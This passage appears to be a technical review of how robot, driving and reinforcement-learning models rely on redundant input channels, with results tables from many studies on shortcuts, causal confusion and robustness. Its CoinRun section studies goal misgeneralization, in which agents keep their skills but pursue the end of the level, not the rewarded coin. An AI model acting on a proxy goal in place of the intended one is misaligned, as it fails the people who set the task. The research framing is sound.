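The first two policies behave differently only when the instruction names a new task. Testing with a blank instruction can't distinguish them, because a robust policy should also infer the task from the scene when it receives no instruction.

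When Fei and colleagues left the instructions blank, OpenVLA-OFT, one of the stronger models, did about as well as before on the tasks that involve picking up different objects. When they replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", success dropped almost to zero. The robots tended to carry on with the original task, as a policy that ignores the instruction would.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three models run without instructions on LIBERO's four groups of tasks. π₀ and π₀.₅ are successive VLAs from the same family.

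| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Given | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Removed | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π₀ | Given | 96.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% |
| π₀ | Removed | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |
| π₀.₅ | Given | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| π₀.₅ | Removed | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |

The ten Goal tasks all use the same scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. A robot that always did the same task would succeed 10% of the time. The low scores without instructions show a lack of information, not brittleness. The drop from 97.9% with instructions also shows that OpenVLA-OFT can use language when the training data require it.

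π₀ also did badly on the other three groups, although the scene usually gives the task away there. A removal test would therefore rank it as the model that relies most on language. But relying on the presence of an instruction is different from following it. When Fang and colleagues gave the models new but feasible tasks in familiar scenes, π₀ completed the new task in 9.6% of trials and the old one in 45.0%.

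### Ignoring an instruction or lacking a skill

A robot policy that fails at a new task may process the instruction correctly but never have learned the movement. Hou and Zhao wrote 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes and checked that each was physically possible. The policy π₀.₅ succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. When only the destination changed, for example from the plate to the stove, it failed in all 260 trials. It succeeded in 29.3% of trials when the object changed and 31.7% when the task was to open a drawer.

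A lack of basic skill doesn't easily explain the failures with new destinations, because the robot could already pick up the object. Fang and colleagues recorded what it did instead. On their new tasks, π₀.₅ completed the instructed task in 13.2% of trials and the original training task in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. If the robot had been following the instruction but lacked the skill, it should more often have tried the new task and failed.

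Fang and colleagues then removed the object used in the original task and kept the new instruction. Average success across the three models rose from 20% to 40%, and the gripper touched the right object in 64% of trials, up from 39%. The models could therefore follow some of these instructions but didn't when a familiar object was in view. The 60% of trials that still failed may reflect missing skills, weak language understanding or both.

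Extra training had limited benefits. Hou and Zhao raised success on one new task from about 4% to 90% by training on that task alone, a gain they attribute to memorization. Training on five new tasks and one original task gave 28% success on the new ones. Adding the rest of the original tasks reduced that to 4%, even though the data still included demonstrations of the new tasks.

Language has some effect in these models. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied the internals of π₀.₅ and NVIDIA's VLA GR00T N1.7 using activation patching and a faster approximation to it. For activation patching, they ran each model with an altered instruction, replaced one layer's activity with that from a run with the original instruction, and measured how the error in the predicted action changed.

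Reversing directions, such as "left" and "right", and deleting the instruction had large effects in both models. Naming an object that was not in the scene had much less effect, and in GR00T N1.7 it had about as little as replacing a noun with a synonym. The models therefore respond to language, but not always to the parts that identify the task. The study compared predicted actions with recorded ones without running the robots, so it did not measure how often these effects change the outcome. For π₀.₅, the fast approximation had almost no correlation with the exact method, so the layer-by-layer results for that model are unreliable.

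### Causal confusion

In driving, the redundant channel can be a result of the expert's own actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a policy that learns to drive from images of the windscreen and dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy can predict braking from the light without detecting pedestrians, but once it is in control, the light stays off until it brakes. A policy trained on images without the dashboard has to learn from the road and drives better. The paper calls this mistake *causal misidentification*, now usually called *causal confusion*.

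Past actions cause the same problem because drivers mostly keep doing what they were just doing. If a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the policy makes ten decisions a second, the right decision is to stay still 299 times and to set off once. A policy that always repeats its previous action gets 99.7% of these right but never sets off. On recordings, the policy receives the expert's previous action, which corrects it after each mistake, but on the road it receives its own, so nothing corrects it.

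This is why a policy's score on recordings can be misleading. An *open-loop* test compares the policy's predictions with what the expert did, while a *closed-loop* test lets the policy act, so its actions affect its later inputs. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes low open-loop error with poor closed-loop performance as typical of causal confusion.

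de Haan and colleagues demonstrated the effect by displaying the previous action on the screen in Atari games. In Pong, this lowered the policy's error on unseen demonstrations but also lowered its score when it played. They also report an earlier experiment by other researchers in a realistic driving game, with and without a record of the car's past positions:

| Policy | Error on recordings (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
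|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 144.9 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 269.0 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy given past positions predicted the expert's behaviour better but drove about half as far and collided nearly twice as often. Because past positions contain useful information about speed, a perfect learner should not have done worse with them. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but the policy without past positions did better on all three driving measures.

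*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) connects several versions of the problem. In the *inertia problem*, a policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the *copycat problem*, a policy that receives past observations learns to repeat its previous action. In another version, a robot ties its actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignores the instruction. Researchers have found fixes for individual cases, but according to the paper, none has been shown to work on another.

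### A car's own speed

Modern driving planners often receive the car's *ego status*, including its speed, acceleration and rate of turning, along with a command such as "turn left". In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested how much planners use ego status. Their tests used nuScenes, the same set of recorded drives used for the car detectors. They built Ego-MLP, a small network that predicts the car's path from ego status alone. They compared it with VAD, a planner that uses both cameras and ego status, and tested VAD with altered inputs. Position error is the average distance between the predicted path and the human driver's path over the next three seconds.

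| Planner and input | Position error | Collisions | Paths that cross a kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, normal input | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD, speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| VAD trained without ego status | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |

Blanking the images raised the position error of the planner VAD by only 9 cm, although its object detection failed completely. Halving the speed reading raised the error by 2.82 m. The version trained without ego status, which includes speed, had an error of 1.25 m, so VAD did much worse with a wrong speed than a similar planner did with none. VAD is therefore brittle to corruption of the speed reading, even though the cameras carry useful information about the car's motion.

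With blank images, VAD's collisions rose by about two thirds and its kerb crossings by half. Li and colleagues describe its planning as largely unaffected, which is true of its position error. That error changed little partly because 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where keeping the same speed and direction is usually correct.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, found a similar gap in the evaluation of SparseDrive, another planner. They removed detected road users from the planner's input one at a time and measured how far the planned path moved. Road users that could physically affect the car had 9.5 times as much influence on average as those that could not. In some individual frames, though, an irrelevant road user moved the path as much as a relevant one. Suppressing the irrelevant ones changed the standard position error by less than 0.1 m, so that score would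 barely reveal a planner's reliance on them. The result depends on simple geometric rules for deciding which road users are relevant.

### What newer driving tests require

Later benchmarks make it harder to succeed with ego status alone. NAVSIM removes many of the easiest scenes and scores a planned path for safety, progress and comfort over four seconds. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) reports that a small network with only ego status scored 66.4 on NAVSIM, while DrivoR, a leading camera-based planner, scored 93.7. Without camera features, DrivoR scored 72.9.

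Löwens and colleagues then replaced the current images with stored features from earlier drives through the same place. These features can show the road layout and where traffic is usually heavy, but not the cars, pedestrians or traffic lights at that moment. The resulting planner, MemoryDrivoR, scored 91.1. It tended to drive cautiously, and its only substantial loss was in progress along the route.

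Ego status helps explain how the planner could stop at red lights it could not see. In most such scenes, the human driver had already begun to brake when the test started. The initial speed and acceleration showed this, and the memory of a junction or crossing ahead was a further cue to keep braking. Over four seconds, continuing the driver's braking was often enough.

This does not show that DrivoR itself ignores current traffic, because Löwens and colleagues retrained the planner to use memories. The retrained planner's score shows how little current information NAVSIM requires. Driving from memory caused much larger losses on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with longer routes and an uninformative starting speed. There, the planner's earlier actions affect the situations it faces later, and no human driver has started braking before it takes control.

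## Reinforcement learning agents with overlapping observations

In *reinforcement learning* there is no expert to copy. The policy tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The usual aim is to maximize the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Nothing in this sum depends on which observations the policy used. If two cues always lead to the same reward in training, the policy can follow either.

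Learning from reward avoids one problem with imitation. The dashboard brake light that caused causal confusion is little use to an agent trained on reward, because the light comes on only after the agent brakes. But the agent experiences the results of its actions only under training conditions, which may never include a missing sensor or two conflicting cues.

### Compounding errors and memory

An image classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't affect the others, but an agent's errors can build up because each action affects what it observes next. If a missing sensor causes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. If the agent can recover from its mistakes, the same error rate may barely lower its score. The score for a whole episode therefore depends on how easily the agent can recover in that environment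 as well as on how much the policy relies on the sensor.

Small mistakes also compound by taking an agent into situations it has not practised. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for short programs that imitate a neural network driving a car in the racing simulator TORCS. When the search used only situations from the network's laps, it found no program that could complete a lap. They then added situations that the programs had got into, each paired with the action the network would have taken. The resulting programs finished on both tracks.

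An agent's successive observations overlap, so the recent past works like another redundant channel. If a pole balanced on a cart was tilting left a moment ago, it is probably still tilting left. An agent with memory can use past observations to estimate the current state when its sensors go blank, although the estimate usually gets worse with every step.

### Blocked sensors in a racing simulator

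The neural network in the TORCS study received readings from 29 sensors. One of the programs, which controlled acceleration, used only the engine speed and the car's position relative to the centre of the track. Verma and colleagues randomly replaced the readings from these two sensors with null values and measured how far each driver got before crashing.

| Track | Chance of blocking | Neural network | Program |
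|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | 50% | 21 m | 1,976 m |
| CG-Speedway-1 | 90% | 17 m | 200 m |
| Aalborg | 50% | 71 m | 1,477 m |
| Aalborg | 90% | 20 m | 287 m |

With all sensors working, the network was the faster driver. It averaged 54 seconds a lap on CG-Speedway-1, compared with 62 for the program.

These results compare two forms of policy and do not isolate the effect of relying on a sensor. The researchers chose the two sensors because the programs depended on them, and did not measure how much the network depended on them. The program also drove more slowly and steered much more smoothly than the network, which may have given it more time to recover from a bad reading. The network crashed on all four unfamiliar tracks even with every sensor working, while the programs finished on all four, so its fragility was not specific to missing sensors.

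A test of reliance would instead block each of the 29 sensors in turn and compare the network with one trained without that sensor.

### Blackouts

In *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference* (2021), Yang, Hung and colleagues disturbed the whole observation at once. At each step, the agent had a fixed chance of receiving only zeros (a blackout) or the previous observation again (a frozen frame). The tasks included balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. A standard deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward from each possible action, could not cope when 20% of observations were disturbed, even after training with the same disturbances.

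The modified network did better than all the alternatives tested. During training it received labels marking the disturbed observations, so it learned to detect them and switch between two sub-networks. A much simpler method, repeating the last action chosen from a good observation, was competitive in some tasks. This method works when the situation changes little from one step to the next.

In *Lights out* (Ordonez, Tromp and colleagues, 2023), an agent had to find its way through a maze. It observed only its position, which was hidden in some places. While blind, it updated an internal estimate from its own actions. Some agents reached the goal even when blind the whole way, in a maze with a shortest route of 40 steps. The researchers trained only three agents per setting, and the results varied widely. The maze also never changed, so an agent could memorize the route, which would not help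 with moving obstacles such as pedestrians in front of a car.

Neither experiment left a second sensor working, so the results show how well an agent copes with a temporary gap in its input, but not whether it can use one channel in place of another.

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, tested agents with several sensors, including driving agents in the simulator CARLA. Each agent had a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next. Their method measures how much the current observation changes the model's estimate of the situation:

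surprise = KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ]

Here hₜ is the agent's memory, xₜ is the current observation and zₜ is the estimated situation. The distribution p is the model's estimate before the observation and q is its estimate afterwards. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart p and q are. The agent looks for the combination of sensors that gives the least surprise and ignores the others.

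The agent can therefore use its memory to decide which sensor to trust when two disagree. When up to five sensors failed, these agents earned higher rewards than agents without the method, though at least one sensor always worked and the agents had trained with sensors randomly missing. Because the method chooses the least surprising sensors, it could ignore the only one that detected something surprising but real, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

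### CoinRun

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then moved it to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

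The coin and the end of the level are cues in the same image rather than separate channels. A tester cannot disconnect either one, but can put them in conflict by moving the coin. Failing to collect the moved coin counts as brittleness because the coin is still visible and agents trained with randomly placed coins learn to collect it.

An agent in a maze game showed a similar preference between two visual cues. It was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it was following colour more than shape.

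The researchers then examined the CoinRun agent more closely. It has an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward. On 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the actor kept going right in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Someone who measured reliance in the critic would therefore have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

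In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues found signs that such an agent's internal features don't represent the coin at all. They trained a second policy to decide when an expert should take over from the agent. A version that received the game image called the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. A version that received only the agent's internal features called the expert less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it was not (13.4%), and seemed to respond to ledges.

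This evidence is indirect, because the second policy may have failed to find information that was there. Langosco and colleagues' agents also reached displaced coins more often than if the coins had been invisible, so the coin may have slightly affected their behavior. If the features do omit the coin, changing only the later layers could not make the agent collect it.

### How often the cues have to separate

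In the CoinRun study, adding levels with the coin in a random place greatly improved the agents' behaviour, even when these were only 2% of the training levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, point out that 2% was the smallest nonzero share the study tried. They varied the share from 0.001% to 10% in three simpler games in which a mouse moves through a maze.

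| Game | Cues that usually agree in training | Share of separating levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin, end of the level | 2% or less |
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese, top-left corner | About 10% |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests, collecting keys | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese, dish | About 1% |

A few separating levels may not be enough. Suppose the reward in each level is between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A policy that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 in average reward, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can end with this policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It shows that the failure is possible, not that it will happen. The games in the table needed different shares of separating levels.

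An agent's reliance on a redundant cue also depends on how far apart the cues are in training. In a CoinRun replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to handle coins anywhere. In Langosco and colleagues' maze with cheese in one corner, the agent kept using location as a cue until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

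Training can also concentrate on the rare levels that separate the cues. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this by choosing levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible reward. The strongest version, which knew the best possible reward exactly, worked in all three games at every non-zero share of cue-separating levels they tried. When the method had to estimate the best reward from experience, it did worse than random sampling on keys and chests.

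### A robot that learned when to trust its terrain map

A walking robot can detect a step with a camera or lidar before reaching it, or with its leg on contact. These channels overlap, but the camera or lidar gives earlier warning. It is also error-prone, because tall grass looks solid and snow can leave the depth map blank.

Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, trained a four-legged robot to use both proprioception and a map of terrain heights. A teacher policy first learned by reinforcement learning in simulation, with perfect knowledge of the terrain. A student policy then learned to imitate the teacher using proprioception and a noisy map. The map had ordinary noise in 60% of training episodes, large offsets in 30%, and noise so strong that it was useless in the other 10%, so the two channels often disagreed during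 training.

The student combines them with a learned gate:

final estimate = g(b) + α × terrain features

Here b is a first estimate made from proprioception, the terrain features and memory, and g is a small network. The gate α contains a number between 0 and 1 for each terrain feature, which the student calculates from b. A value near 0 blocks that feature's direct route into the final estimate. The feature can still influence the final estimate through b, so the student also has to learn to discount it there.

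With working sensors, the robot reliably climbed steps up to 30.5 cm high, whereas an earlier controller that used only proprioception began to fail at 20 cm. On flat ground, it walked twice as fast as it did with the earlier controller. When the researchers covered its sensors, it bumped into the first stair, revised its estimate of the terrain and climbed up. On the way down it landed hard but kept its balance. When a foam block that looked solid gave way under its foot, the robot resolved the conflict by lowering its estimate of the ground's height, and it kept the correction after lifting the foot.

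With its terrain sensors covered, the robot lost the advance warning that only they provide, but it could still use information from its legs. A robot that uses redundancy well should behave this way, although the test was a demonstration on two stairs and does not give a failure rate. The gate was learned by imitation, since only the teacher learned from reward.

### Later walking robots

*Learning Perceptive Bipedal Locomotion over Irregular Terrain* (2023) applied the same kind of gated estimate to a two-legged robot. In *KiVi* (2025), a four-legged robot walked cautiously but steadily when its camera was covered, while a version that did not process proprioception separately sometimes pitched abruptly.

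*PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports results that help separate the effect of training from that of the gate. The teacher trained with its terrain map randomly hidden, so it also learned to walk without one. The student received depth images, estimated how uncertain its reading of the terrain was, and used the gate to shut out vision completely when it seemed unreliable. The table gives success rates in simulation under severe visual corruption, each from 100 attempts.

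| Version | Rough ground | Uphill | Downhill | Upstairs | Downstairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher never practised without the map | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher practised without it, no uncertainty estimate or gate | 96% | 79% | 84% | 73% | 91% |
| Full system | 100% | 99% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Most of the improvement came from the teacher's practice, and the uncertainty estimate and gate together added 4 to 22 points. The zeros may exaggerate how badly an ordinary policy would do because, if the student's training was otherwise unchanged, it was copying a teacher that had never learned to act without a map. The test left out gaps and high platforms because a robot cannot prepare for these without vision, so failing there would not show brittleness.

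Researchers disagree about whether to shut off vision completely. *CAP* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, argues that switching to blind walking treats partly corrupted depth images as useless. It proposes cleaning up the images' features and blending them in continuously. Wang and colleagues chose an all-or-nothing gate because their teacher had trained only with the terrain features fully present or fully absent, so partial values would be unfamiliar to the policy.

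### Evidence available before the failure

Verma et al. knew which sensors their programs relied on before blocking them, because the sensors are named in the code. They therefore knew which faults to test, but not how far the car would get. For CoinRun, Langosco et al. and Trinh et al. inferred what the agents relied on after seeing them fail. During a fault, the walking robots' gates and the surprise score from Zollicoffer et al. estimate whether a sensor is trustworthy, not how well the agent would do without it.

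Yang and colleagues came closest to predicting robustness from clean observations. For the pole-balancing task, they used these observations to estimate how much an agent's input could change before it chose a different action. They also measured how often the agent's actions under disturbance matched those it would have chosen from clean observations.

The standard network's robustness score was nearly the same when small changes designed to mislead the agent were made to 10% of observations (0.169) as when they were made to 20% (0.171), but the share of matching actions fell from 62% to 10%. Doubling the number of disturbed observations could explain some of that fall. The score also treats the observation as a whole, so it cannot show which part the agent relies on.

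## Whether measured reliance predicts failure

Removing the lidar lowers BEVFusion's score by 0.658, and that drop is also the measure of its reliance on lidar. The reliance figure therefore doesn't predict the drop, because the two are the same measurement. This circularity is harder to spot in a correlation between a reliance score and a loss.

### What counts as a prediction

To count as a prediction, a measurement of reliance must differ in some way from the test that reveals the failure. The measurement can be of the network's internals, and the failure in its behaviour. It can use one perturbation, such as shuffling, to predict the effect of another, such as fog. It can also come from one dataset or training run and predict the results of another. Repeating a blanking test on new data is the easiest case. A match may be useful to an engineer who wants to know whether last year's result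 still holds, but it shows only that the measurement is repeatable.

Comparing reliance with failure can also be circular because both are measured as drops from the same clean score. Suppose that four detectors score 60, 70, 80 and 90 on clean data, and that all of them fall to 50 both when a tester blanks the lidar and in fog. Their reliance on lidar, measured by blanking, is 10, 20, 30 and 40 points, and so is their loss in fog. The correlation is perfect, although all four do equally well in fog. To avoid this, researchers can compare models with similar clean scores or check whether reliance predicts the loss better than the clean score does.

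A reliance score may correlate with the total performance lost when a channel fails just because it detects which channels are informative. To forecast brittleness, the score has to track how far the model's performance falls below that of a model trained on the remaining channels alone.

### Shuffling and natural corruption

Godfrey and colleagues used their satellite-image networks' reliance on colour and near-infrared to forecast how the networks would respond to corrupted inputs. They measured reliance by shuffling each input, then applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and simulated snow, at five strengths. They corrupted colour alone, near-infrared alone, or both.

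| Network | Input with the higher shuffling score | Input whose corruption did more harm |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft classifier, early fusion | Colour | Colour, slightly |
| Aircraft classifier, late fusion | Near-infrared | About equal |
| Land segmentation, early fusion | Colour | Colour |
| Land segmentation, late fusion | Colour | Colour |

The shuffling scores never predicted the wrong direction. As expected, the late-fusion segmentation network relied less on near-infrared and was more robust when only near-infrared was corrupted. The classifiers' clean accuracies were all within a point of each other, so clean accuracy cannot explain the differences in their results.

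The evidence is still thin. If shuffling scores could not predict failure, all three clear comparisons would still match by chance one time in eight. The match for the early-fusion classifier is doubtful because its confidence intervals overlap. Godfrey and colleagues trained five classifiers of each design but only one segmentation network of each, so the segmentation results might change with another training run.

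The averages also mix very different faults. One of them, a local distortion that moves pixels around, raised the segmentation scores as it got stronger, perhaps because the researchers did not move the labels to match. They also applied the same simulated snow to both inputs, although real snow looks dark in infrared. When they corrupted both inputs at once, all the classifiers lost similar amounts of accuracy, including those that used only one input, so knowing which channel a network prefers is little help in predicting how it will handle a fault that affects both.

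### Information in a model's predictions

Liang and colleagues tried to forecast robustness from ordinary data alone. They applied partial information decomposition to the predictions of ten types of model, in place of the true labels, to estimate redundancy R, the unique parts U₁ and U₂, and synergy S. They compared these estimates with the drop in accuracy when a channel was missing.

A channel's unique information correlated at 0.8 with the drop from losing that channel. Drops were large when unique information was high, but they were not always small when it was low. Among cases with at most 0.05 bits of unique information, the drop had a correlation of 0.73 with synergy and only 0.01 with redundancy.

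This pattern follows largely from the definitions, because losing channel 1 removes U₁ + S and leaves R intact. The experiment shows that the rough estimates are good enough for the pattern to appear in measured accuracies, but it is not independent evidence about what makes a model robust.

The calculation also assumes that the model makes full use of the remaining channel. In the earlier three-model example, it would therefore predict that Model A loses nothing without input 1, when in fact Model A's performance falls to chance.

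When the channels are not exact copies, a model's predictions can sometimes reveal which channel it relies on. In one synthetic dataset, the label depended only on information shared by both channels. The predictions of nine of the ten models contained at most 0.02 bits of information unique to channel 1, but the tenth model's contained 0.20 bits. A plausible explanation is that the tenth model relied mainly on channel 1 and picked up irrelevant details that channel 2 did not contain.

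Differences in how much the models learned may also inflate the correlation of 0.8. On a dataset where only channel 1 mattered, the unique information in the predictions ranged from 0 bits for a model with 48% accuracy to 0.56 bits for two models with 74%. A model that has learned little has little unique information in its predictions and little accuracy to lose. Differences between datasets could also inflate the correlation, since any competent model will need channel 1 when the label depends only on that channel.

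The drop itself is ambiguous in a more basic way. Liang and colleagues subtract "the unimodal performance when Xᵢ is missing" from the full accuracy. This could mean the accuracy of the same model without the channel, or that of a separate model trained on the other channel. In the second case, the experiment predicts how much information a channel adds and does not test brittleness.

### Action margin

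In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) looked for a warning sign inside robot policies. They trained vision-language-action models on two simulated tasks, which involved picking up a bowl from different places. Each task had its own camera viewpoint, so the viewpoint and the instruction were redundant. At test time, they paired each instruction with the other task's viewpoint. A policy that follows the instruction reaches for the correct bowl position, while one that has learned the viewpoint as a shortcut reaches for the other. The *shortcut rate* is the share of these swapped trials in which the gripper is nearer the wrong position when it first closes.

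The *action margin* estimates this preference without moving the robot. It uses the activity in the policy's last layer at the positions that determine its actions, averaged into one list of numbers, h. The researchers first record the average activity for each of the two normal pairings. For a swapped pair, c_task is the average for the normal pairing with the same instruction, and c_cue is the average for the normal pairing with the same viewpoint. The margin compares the distances to the two:

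m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

If c_task and c_cue are 10 units apart, and h is 2 units from c_task and 9 from c_cue, the margin is (2 − 9)/10 = −0.7. A margin of −1 means the activity matches the instructed task exactly, and +1 means it matches the task suggested by the viewpoint. Gerigk and colleagues averaged the margin over the first image of every recorded demonstration.

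They calculated it for seven models, each trained with small, medium and large differences between the viewpoints. Across the 21 combinations, the margin and the shortcut rate had a Kendall's tau of 0.83. If there were no ties, this would mean that both measures ranked about 92% of the pairs of combinations in the same order.

More obvious predictors, such as model size and general benchmark results, did badly. SmolVLA, a much smaller model than π₀ or π₀.₅, took no shortcuts. A variant built on Qwen2.5-VL, the vision-language model with the best general benchmark results, had a high shortcut rate and rarely succeeded.

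Where in the network reliance is measured also matters. Gerigk and colleagues blocked the action positions from attending to one input in one layer at a time, and recorded how the margin changed. In the three models they present, the image pushed the early layers towards the viewpoint's task. The models differed in whether later layers used the instruction to correct this, so measuring only the early layers could have missed the difference.

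The margin predicts less than the correlation suggests, because it uses the same swapped pairs as the robot test. It saves time by indicating early how a conflict test is likely to turn out. But someone must first suspect that the viewpoint is a shortcut and create the conflict, so the margin cannot reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

The 21 data points also come from only seven models, some of which share components. SmolVLA and a version with an untrained action network use the same vision-language model, as do π₀ and another of the variants. The reported p-value, about one in seven million, is too small if it treats the data points as independent.

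Finally, a model can avoid the shortcut without doing the task. The table gives averages over three training runs with the largest viewpoint difference. SmolVLA-VLM has the untrained action network, and SmolVLA-V1 uses an older vision-language model.

| Model | Success, normal pairs | Success, swapped pairs | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 34% | 4% | 17% |
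| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| π₀ | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π₀.₅ | 66% | 0% | 100% |

SmolVLA never followed the viewpoint but still failed 90% of the swapped trials, so a margin that correctly predicted its shortcut rate would have been badly misleading about how often it succeeded.

The figure for SmolVLA-VLM has a standard deviation of 28 points, which is consistent with one run near 50% and two near zero. Gerigk and colleagues had seen no shortcuts from this model in their main comparison. A measurement on one trained copy may therefore not apply to another.

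A related score, *language share*, compares how far the policy's internal activity moves when the instruction changes with how far it moves when the viewpoint changes. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher values mean more influence from language. Penalizing attention to the image during training raised language share above 0.9 in every model evaluated, but π₀ still took the shortcut in 68% of swapped trials and π₀.₅ in 79%. A reliance score can therefore stop predicting failure once training pushes the model towards a good score.

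### Subspace rotation

*Do More Modalities Always Help?* looks for signs of brittleness in a model's weights. It examines whether training with images changed what each layer responds to, and whether larger changes went with larger losses when the images were missing.

A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. The singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ lists the input directions that the layer amplifies, in the columns of V, from strongest to weakest. The researchers take the k strongest directions from the multimodal model and from its text-only partner, and measure the angles between the two sets:

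θᵢ = arccos σᵢ(V_bothᵀ V_text)

Here σᵢ is the i-th singular value of the product, and the *subspace rotation* is the average of the angles. For example, suppose each layer has one dominant direction. If the text-only layer responds to a text feature alone, and the multimodal layer responds to 0.96 of that feature plus 0.28 of an image feature, the angle is arccos 0.96, or about 16 degrees.

Larger rotations in the layers that combine text and images were correlated with larger losses. The correlation was 0.91 across all 27 settings, with angles and losses rescaled within each of four model families. Without rescaling, it ranged from 0.86 to 0.93 within the three families that had more than three data points.

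Much of this could reflect differences between the datasets, of which there are only three. The average loss was 2.0 points on memes, 3.1 on chest X-rays and 9.1 on SNLI-VE, the dataset of pictures and sentences. Based on the published losses, ignoring the weights and predicting the average rescaled loss for each dataset would give a correlation of about 0.84 with the actual rescaled losses. That figure is inflated because the averages come from the same losses they are used to predict, but it still makes 0.91 less impressive than it looks.

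The amount of training might explain part of the link. SNLI-VE has 353,482 training examples, compared with 8,500 memes and 2,928 X-rays. Even with fewer passes through the data, the SNLI-VE models had far more opportunity to move away from their shared starting weights. A convincing test would compare models trained for the same length of time on one dataset.

The three basic fusion models on SNLI-VE allow a small version of this comparison. The table gives the rotation of three layers in each model. The interaction layer is the first fusion layer in the concatenation and gated models, and an attention layer in the third.

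| Fusion method | Loss without images | Image projection | Interaction layer | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 13.18 points | 19.3° | 11.4° | 1.7° |
| Gated | 14.83 points | 17.8° | 12.4° | 1.3° |
| Cross-attention | 20.29 points | 16.1° | 16.0° | 1.9° |

The interaction layers rank the models correctly, but the image projections rank them in reverse order. The gate in the gated model, which rotated by 10.9 degrees, could also represent the interaction, but using it would put the gated model below the concatenation model, and the ranking would no longer be correct. The forecast therefore depends on which layer is chosen, and that choice should come before anyone has seen the losses.

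Rotation was also a poor guide to which layer to repair. On the X-ray task without the image, editing the most rotated layer recovered 0.34 points. Editing a different layer, selected by combining rotation with a measure of errors in the layer's features, recovered 1.41 points.

In practice, measuring rotation requires a text-only model with the same design and starting weights. Anyone who has trained that model can blank the images in the multimodal one and compare the two scores. This takes little extra work and measures the shortfall directly, whereas rotation's correlation of 0.91 is with the total loss, which includes the information that the image added. Rotation would be more useful if it predicted failures that are harder to test, such as failures when the image and the text conflict, but the study does not examine this.

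### Shape bias

Researchers have tested shape and texture bias as general predictors for longer. They measure these biases with images that pair one object's shape with another's texture. Many tried to make networks more robust by making them favour shape. Gavrikov and Keuper concluded in 2024 that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a network generalizes. Burgert and colleagues repeat this conclusion and cite evidence that training on stylized images may improve robustness regardless of its effect on shape bias. The same training could therefore make a network both more robust and more biased towards shape without one causing the other.

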